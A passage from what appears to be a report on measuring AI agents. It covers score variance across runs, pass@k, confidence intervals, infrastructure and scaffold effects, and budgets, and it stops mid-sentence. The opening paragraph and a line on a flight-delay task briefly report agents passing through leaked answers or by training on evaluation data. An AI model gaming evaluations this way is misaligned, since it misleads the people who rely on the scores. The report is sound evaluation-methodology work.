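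Evaluators also have to decide what to do with attempts where they catch the agent scoring without doing the task. Counting them all as failures is simple but can make the agent look worse than it is. Opus 4.6, for example, answered eight of its 11 leaked BrowseComp questions correctly without the leaks. Rerunning the task with the leak closed gives a fairer result but requires another attempt.

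## How much does a score change when the same agent is run again?

A score can change even when the agent, the tasks and the grader stay the same. A model's output is partly random, and servers and websites don't always respond the same way, so the agent usually solves a slightly different set of tasks on a second run. Many published scores come from a single run, which doesn't show how large this variation is.

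### Ten runs of each agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each of the six agents at two temperatures, the value recommended for the model and 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the token it rates most likely. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

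The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically lie from their average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A developer could therefore run the same agent twice and see a "gain" of two or three points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, publishing only the best of ten runs would typically overstate the average by about 2.3 points.

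Results on individual tasks vary more than the total score, because tasks gained and lost partly cancel out. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that develop web software, includes two sets of runs with the same model that differ only in whether a simulated user steps in after a failed first attempt. Although conditions were the same through the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed that attempt in one set and failed it in the other, even at temperature 0.

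### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A model computes long sums of rounded numbers, and the order of addition can change the last digits. That order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests from different users. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. That token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

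In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to let programmers loop over the pages of Django's Paginator class. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

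Most runs diverge even sooner. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding and unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark. At the recommended temperature of 1.0, the typical pair diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, it diverged at the 56th, still within the first 1% of the trajectory. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

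Temperature 0 can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At a lower temperature, the model may always solve a task that it previously solved in 60% of attempts, and always fail one that it solved in 40%. Repeated runs would then agree more closely, but the score would be no better an estimate of what the agent can do at its normal temperature.

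### Success in one, any or all of several attempts

With repeated attempts, evaluators can ask more than how often an agent succeeds on average. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

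pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Both formulas consider every possible group of k attempts. Pass@k leaves out the groups with only failures, and pass^k counts only the groups with no failures. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks, and k is 2. For each task, there are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to choose two attempts. On the export bug, two attempts succeed and two fail, so one of the six pairs contains only failures and one contains only successes.

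| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Export bug | 2 of 4 | 50% | 5/6 = 83% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Hard task | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 61% | 39% |

If every attempt at each task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, pass@2 would be 75% and pass^2 would be 25%. The actual figures are closer together because a second attempt doesn't change the result on the easy task or the hard one.

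On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%. If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, these would be about 88% (1 − 0.656⁵) and 0.5% (0.344⁵). The agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts mainly help with the tasks in between.

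*AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of one agent on 32 coding scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran a web agent with Gemini 3 Flash three times on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. It solved 47.8% of the tasks on average, 54.0% at least once and 42.2% all three times.

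Pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise a successful attempt and discard the others. A programmer can do this with five patches for the export bug, but an agent that makes five attempts to buy a kettle may place five orders. Pass^k is more relevant for work that is hard to undo or that nobody will check. Pass@k is also sensitive to false positives, because each additional attempt is another chance to pass by mistake. If a grader independently passes 5% of incorrect attempts, an agent that can't solve a task has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

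### Which tasks, and how each attempt went

The score would also have been different if the benchmark's designers had picked another 500 tasks of the same kind. Miller therefore separates two sources of uncertainty, the choice of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. With n tasks and K attempts at each,

variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_attempts / K) / n.

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and V_attempts measures how unpredictable an attempt at a given task is. Running more attempts per task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

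If each task gets one attempt, graded as pass or fail, the two terms add up to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and the rate the agent would achieve on all tasks of this kind, is the square root of the variance. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 89 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error for the same score would be 4.2 points.

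Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in the researchers' own simple scaffold, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single run. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which reflects only variation between attempts, since the tasks were the same each time. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for about 1.9 points, because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total. Averaging ten runs reduces the total from 2.2 points to about 1.9, and more runs would hardly reduce it further.

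Most evaluators want to know how an agent performs on work similar to these 500 tasks. Error bars based only on repeated runs are too narrow for that purpose because they omit the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Evaluators interested only in these 500 tasks can ignore that uncertainty. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make successive changes to web applications, reports standard deviations from three runs but warns that they do not cover the choice of its 32 applications. Three runs also give only a rough standard deviation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that evaluators get a far more accurate estimate from the same data if they measure how results vary on each task instead of comparing total scores.

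These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Many of WebArena's 812 tasks share a template, and an agent that fails one variant will often fail the others, so the suite provides less information than 812 independent tasks would. Miller recommends grouping related tasks when calculating the standard error. Doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

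### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A comparison between two agents is more precise if both attempt the same tasks and the evaluator compares their results task by task. Suppose agent A solves 80% of 500 tasks and agent B solves 77%, with these invented results:

| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves the task** | 370 | 30 |
| **A fails the task** | 15 | 85 |

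Someone who has only the two percentages must treat them as separate measurements. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points, so a lead of three points could easily be due to chance. But the agents had the same result on 455 of the tasks, and those tasks do not affect the difference. Only the 45 tasks on which they disagreed matter:

√(45 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

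The 15 in the formula is A's lead in tasks (30 − 15). The 95% confidence interval for A's lead now runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The improvement depends on how often the agents agree. If A alone had solved 60 tasks and B alone 45, the lead would still be three points but its standard error would be 2.0. Wang measured the agreement between many pairs of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one agent's score. For two agents near 80%, that is 1.8 points, so a lead has to reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. If developers publish only a percentage, and not the results for individual tasks, the lead has to reach about five points.

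### How many runs a comparison needs

More runs reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from the attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs to give an evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at the median of 1.5 points, a gain of two points requires 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. A gain of one point requires 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, and 36 runs of SWE-bench Verified mean 18,000 attempts per agent. A gain of ten points would usually show up in a single run.

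Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one configuration of a coding agent initially led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the two were tied on that task and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035, too little to distinguish from zero. The original lead came from one unusually bad attempt by the lower-scoring configuration.

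The figures of 9 and 36 runs apply only to a comparison on the same 500 tasks. To conclude that one agent is better at such work in general, an evaluator also needs enough tasks. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, ten attempts per task instead of one reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited attempts would not reduce it below about 6.6. Repetition helps most when the two systems are very similar, such as successive versions of the same model, because the same tasks tend to be difficult for both.

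### The effect of memory and computing power

Repeated runs average out random variation, but not a consistent difference between two test setups. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* showed that the resources available to the container can change a coding agent's score by several points.

Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its attempts ended because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut it down as soon as it used more, so even a brief peak could end an attempt. The leaderboard's system allowed temporary peaks.

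Anthropic tested the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The score was six points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this increase. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running demanding tests.

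One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a full set of data-science libraries, which works under generous memory limits but uses up the memory under tight ones before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library. Tight limits favour the second approach, so changing the limits can change which AI model scores higher. Both limits are valid, but the resulting scores measure somewhat different abilities.

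The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Over ten attempts at each of 227 tasks, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two do not measurably differ. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points until evaluators document and match their setups.

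Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. Anthropic has not measured this effect but suggests spreading runs across different times of day and several days.

### Faults and changes on websites

Web agents depend on pages that may load slowly, incompletely or not at all. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measured how much these faults affect agents by placing a program between the agent and the website that could delay or replace the site's responses. The researchers tested agents using GPT-4o on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a suite of imitations of popular sites. In a simulated network error, the agent waited ten seconds and then received an error page. In a simulated server error, it received the standard code for an internal failure. In a further test, the researchers told the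 agent to refresh the page when it encountered a temporary error.

| Suite | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

Many agents gave up when they saw a network error. On WebArena, the average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. On WebVoyager, advising the agent to refresh restored almost the whole score, so it could recover but did not try to unprompted. On REAL, the advice made no meaningful difference, since 4.5% and 3.6% are only one task apart. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors, probably because its scaffold sends it to Google when a page fails.

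The researchers inserted these faults on purpose, so the drops are much larger than the normal variation between runs. But even rare faults can affect a comparison. If a fault that cuts the success rate from 42% to 2% occurs in 5% of attempts, the score falls by two points. The agents tested are old, and newer ones may recover more often. Kara and colleagues later trained a small model on examples of successful recovery, which raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms.

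Without deliberate faults, web scores vary about as much as coding scores. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran an agent using GPT-5-mini three times on WebArena, VisualWebArena and a suite of tasks in customer-management software. The best and worst runs differed by up to 4.4 points on a single WebArena site, GitLab, or eight of its 180 tasks. When the agent could save lessons from each task for use in later ones, the gap on that site grew to 7.8 points. A lucky or unlucky result early in a run then affects which lessons the agent saves, and so its later attempts.

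*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web tasks, repeated some of its evaluations three times on live sites and found standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. It attributes this variation mainly to changes on the sites, because the models ran at temperature 0. The experiments on SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on that explanation, because the models could have caused much of the variation.

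Expired tasks matter more over longer periods. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year, so an agent tested in December may score lower than an equally good one tested in January. Repeating the December run would not correct this, but testing both agents in the same weeks avoids most of the problem.

### Hundreds of attempts at one task

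A benchmark's average score doesn't show how much the result of a single task can vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) study this variation using 584 attempts at one machine-learning task, collected in September 2026. The agent receives a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and must improve its predictions. The researchers then test the finished program on a million flights the agent has not seen. The score is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

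In the main experiment, six agents, built by combining three scaffolds with two models, each attempted the task 52 times with the same instructions, data and budget. With rule-breaking attempts excluded, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between attempts by the same agent was typically 0.0107, so one attempt is very weak evidence of which agent is better. When two agents with the same model were compared based on three attempts each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

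Over a further 156 attempts, a larger model from the same family as one of the first two scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller model, far more than chance could explain with so many attempts. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have won 28% of the time. To detect a difference of this size, an evaluator would need about 21 attempts with each model. The differences between scaffolds were smaller and would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts each to detect.

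These numbers apply to one task and may be very different for others. The researchers also used models that other companies hosted and could have changed during the experiment.

Making three attempts and keeping the best one that follows the rules raises the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model does. Checking for rule violations is essential because ten of the 312 attempts in the main experiment broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

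## How can agents with different scaffolds and budgets be compared?

When Anthropic measured the effect of memory limits, it kept the model and the scaffold the same. Scores published by different developers are rarely this easy to compare. One developer may let its model work for hours in a scaffold built for it, while another may use a general-purpose scaffold and stop every attempt after 50 steps. A reader can attribute a difference between such scores to the model, the scaffold or the budget only if the other two were the same.

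### What the parts of a scaffold do

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding agents along 12 design dimensions. These design choices affect whether the model's errors spread or get corrected. If two agents differ in both model and scaffold, studying their trajectories cannot show whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference in behaviour.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured some of these effects. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Most tests used SWE-bench Verified, which they divided into 45 hard tasks, each estimated to take a developer at least an hour, and 447 others. They also repeated many runs unchanged to see how much results varied by chance.

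Removing some tools made little difference to a strong model. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks with all its tools, 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, and 34 without the command line. A small Qwen model in OpenCode scored 11 points lower when the scaffold's search program was missing, but 45 tasks are too few to be confident about a difference of that size.

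Context management matters because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history when it grows too long, but mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 11 of its 45 attempts at the hard tasks. The other two scaffolds solved only three of those 11 tasks, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.

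The rule for when to stop or retry had a larger effect. When a model's reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode finished eight to nine points behind the other two scaffolds. On the affected tasks, a higher limit raised the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation that cut-off replies contributed to the gap, but the increase is not quite statistically significant.

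Web scaffolds also divide up the work differently. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025) describes one with three trained components, which propose actions, locate the right element on the page and validate the result. A scaffold's instructions can conflict with the benchmark's. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they cannot find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the instructions in their own scaffold were to give an answer anyway and report the failure in a separate field. Some models then put an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

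### The same models in different scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues designed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to vary models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 attempts costing about $40,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are useful for studying scaffolds but not for judging current agents.

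On Online-Mind2Web, they tested models in both SeeAct and Browser Use. HAL's pages for *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* give these results, each from one run on the 300 tasks:

| Model | SeeAct | Cost | Browser Use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
| o3 | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | 38.3% | $926 |
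| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |

GPT-5 scores almost six points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct but eight points lower in Browser Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct and Anthropic's in Browser Use, although GPT-4.1 is an exception.

They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct but scored two points lower. That comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. When only the scaffold changed, Browser Use cost about six times as much as SeeAct with Claude Sonnet 4 and about four times as much with GPT-5.

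According to an October 2026 notice on HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, some of these costs are exactly double what they should be because the software counted the same model response twice. The HAL team has not yet corrected the error, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4.6 to 18 instead of nine. The costs also leave out the discount that model providers give for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed.

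For coding, Kapoor and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the same model scored higher in SWE-Agent, which is built for such tasks, than in a general-purpose scaffold. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, GPT-4.1 has one entry at 44% and another at 2%, and o3 has one at 46% and another at 0%. Scores this close to zero suggest that the model and the scaffold were barely working together, so they are little evidence of whether the model can fix bugs.

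HAL also tested whether models do better when they reason for longer before acting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's claim that longer reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs is overstated, because the 21 include ties. Most of the comparisons also rest on single runs.

More reasoning can still be poor value with newer models. A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page tracks how code quality declines as agents repeatedly change the same program. By its strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 196 steps (16.3%) at a very high reasoning setting, at $3.87 per step, and 29 (14.8%) at a medium setting, at $1.33 per step. The two runs also used different versions of the Codex scaffold.

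### How a weak scaffold hid a strong model

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for the benchmark. In December 2025, the HAL team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% with Claude Code. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had adapted the scaffold and submitted the result.

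Carlini also found grading errors. The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on the results. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had several valid interpretations, but the grader accepted only one. The HAL team checked the disputed answers by hand and removed one task whose data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

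The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough for these grading errors to matter. Part of the increase from 42% to 95% came from correcting the grading, but the first 36 points came from changing the scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

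With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored higher than the newer Opus 4.5. A safety team relying on this comparison would have concluded that the new model was less capable, when it could already do most of the tasks. Opus 4.5's better result, in Claude Code, was also cheaper. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists that run at $87, compared with $153 or more for the runs that scored 42%.

The HAL team does not know why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

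METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's own default scaffold, and that GPT-5 did no better in Codex. It compared scaffolds by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. One of METR's default scaffolds is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. CORE-Agent may therefore have been unusually bad for Opus 4.5, rather than Claude Code unusually good.

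### Similar pass rates at very different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing the tokens used in all 50 attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
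|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, pass rates differed by at most eight points across scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The small differences in pass rates do not prove that the scaffolds are equally good. With 50 tasks, an eight-point difference is only four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 18 points. A separate breakdown in the paper lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap ten points.

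The 40-fold gap should also be treated with caution because Goose may count tokens differently from the other two scaffolds. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns per attempt and about 750 tokens per turn. That seems low, since scaffolds normally resend the whole conversation at every turn. Liu and Han measured almost 1,400 tokens in the first call alone, even with mini-SWE-agent, the lightest of their three scaffolds. Vats and Golev used each scaffold's own totals and acknowledge that differences in accounting could contribute to the gap.

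Liu and Han calculated costs from one price list per model and found smaller differences. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and did not solve detectably more tasks. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold that sends fewer of these tokens per call is not necessarily cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used more tokens in total.

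### Why scaffold effects range from nothing to 50 points

Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which the scores of five scaffolds using the same model spanned 27.4 points. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. Most of that 54-point gap is unrelated to how well the scaffold supports programming. The near-zero scores on HAL may have a similar cause.

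Other large scaffold effects are real because one scaffold lets the model do something that another does not. This is why the best WebArena-Pro scores were twice as high in coding scaffolds as in the simple browser scaffold. There is less reason for scores to differ between two scaffolds that both provide a command line and a workable way to edit files.

When Liu and Han compared three mature, carefully connected scaffolds, the average differences almost disappeared. On the hard tasks, switching the scaffold typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent, while switching the model changed 26%. On the 447 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

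Averages can hide opposite effects. OpenCode was eight to nine points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A developer who tests a scaffold with one model therefore cannot assume that it will help another.

A single run can also produce a spurious scaffold effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 447 tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

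### One scaffold for all models, or each in its own

Many evaluators run every model in the same scaffold, which shows which model does better under the same conditions. The SWE-bench leaderboard's default view for Verified uses mini-SWE-agent, as does Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% in September 2026. An independent evaluator can add a new model without building anything new, and scores remain comparable over time as long as the scaffold stays the same.

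But the same scaffold can suit one model better than another. The Center for AI Safety tested OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The smallest model is 13 points behind the largest in the Terminus-2 scaffold, but less than three points behind in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, six points ahead of GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold. In the developers' own published results, GPT-5.4 leads by four points, with 57.7% against the 53.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, although the developers' test conditions may have differed in more than the scaffold.

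The case for testing each model in its native scaffold is that people mostly use models inside products such as Codex and Claude Code, and developers may train their models to work well in them. Such a test shows which product does better, but not whether a good result comes from the model, and its result may not stay valid for long. Liu and Han cite research by Ben Sghaier and colleagues showing that popular coding scaffolds release more than two updates a day. Over 35 successive releases of one scaffold, the score with a fixed model did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

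A buyer who wants a finished product should look at native results, while a company that plans to put a model into its own software will learn more from a common scaffold similar to its own. A safety team needs to know the most that a model can do, and neither approach is guaranteed to show this. The team would have to try several scaffolds, including the native one, and use the best result, because a determined user could do the same.

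Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page combines the two approaches. Its standard scaffold is a simple loop with a few tools that match those of the leading developers, and the page lists some results from Claude Code and Codex separately. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested key models and now leaves the old results out of its default graph. The HAL team had assumed it could use one scaffold for all models, but after the CORE-Bench result it began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

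### What a budget limits

Evaluators can cap the number of steps, tokens, dollars or minutes. Each kind of cap favours different agents:

- **Steps** are easy to count but not equivalent. An agent that writes one long script may do more in a step than another does in ten clicks. In Claude Code, calls made by helper agents did not count towards the 300-step limit that Liu and Han set.
- **Tokens** are closer to the actual amount of computation, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a cap may or may not include cached input.
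- **Money** matters to buyers, but prices change. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.
- **Time** matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it depends on how busy the model provider's servers are.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that reaches the cap. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones per task. It tells the model after each turn how much is left, and if the model exceeds a limit, Epoch AI grades the code as it stands. An interrupted coding attempt can still pass if the agent had already fixed the bug and was only checking its work, but a web agent that has filled in an order form without submitting it will fail.

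Leaving out attempts that reach a time, step or reply-length limit can make an inefficient agent look better. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 7.9 points behind Claude Code when Liu and Han counted every graded attempt. When they dropped tasks on which either scaffold reached a limit, the gap shrank to 3.4 points. Their main results include these attempts because running into limits is part of how a scaffold performs. They exclude only attempts that failed because of test infrastructure faults.

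A tight token cap mainly favors scaffolds that produce less output. On the 447 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds passed about 83% in the first run. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores as if every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 tokens had failed. Claude Code, which typically produced the least output, scored 53.5%, OpenCode scored 49.2%, and mini-SWE-agent, which typically produced the most, scored 33.7%. An actual cap might have a smaller effect, because an agent that knows its limit in advance can try to use fewer tokens.

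### Several attempts and a selector

Some scaffolds use their budget to generate several solutions but submit only one. Their results are lower than pass@k because the scaffold has to choose without seeing the hidden tests. Its selector might run tests that the agent wrote or ask a model to compare the candidates.

Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of fixing a bug in each attempt. With three attempts, at least one patch is correct 87.5% of the time. If a selector that chooses which patch to submit picks a correct one in 80% of those cases, the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Choosing a patch at random would give a 50% success rate, the same as making one attempt. The selected patch still counts as a single submission, so a leaderboard may list the agent beside others that made only one attempt at a third of the cost.

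*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) compared such scaffolds on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with older models. Agentless and AutoCodeRover both write several candidate patches, and Agentless uses test results to choose one. With the model Qwen3-32B, Agentless solved 48% of the tasks and AutoCodeRover 38%. But Agentless used an average of 12 minutes of processing time on the local computer per task, compared with 35 seconds for AutoCodeRover.

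Fan and colleagues therefore also average the share of tasks solved over all time limits from zero to 30 minutes. An agent that solves 40% of tasks scores 40 if it solves them instantly and 20 if each solution takes 15 minutes. AutoCodeRover scores 37.9 and Agentless 30.3, so the order reverses. When they use tokens instead of time, Agentless leads again.

Failed attempts can also use up much of a budget. In the same study, SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini spent on average more than four times as much on a failed attempt as on a successful one. A lower spending cap can therefore sometimes save a lot of money without losing many solutions.

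### When the better agent depends on the budget

Consider two invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A works quickly and gives up early:

- It solves 40 tasks for $0.20 each and 20 for $0.80 each.
- It fails the other 40 and stops after spending $1 on each.

Agent B investigates more thoroughly:

- It solves 30 tasks for $0.80 each, 40 for $1.60 each and 10 for $3 each.
- It never solves the other 20 and continues until it reaches the cap.

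If an attempt that reaches the cap without a solution counts as a failure, the results are as follows:

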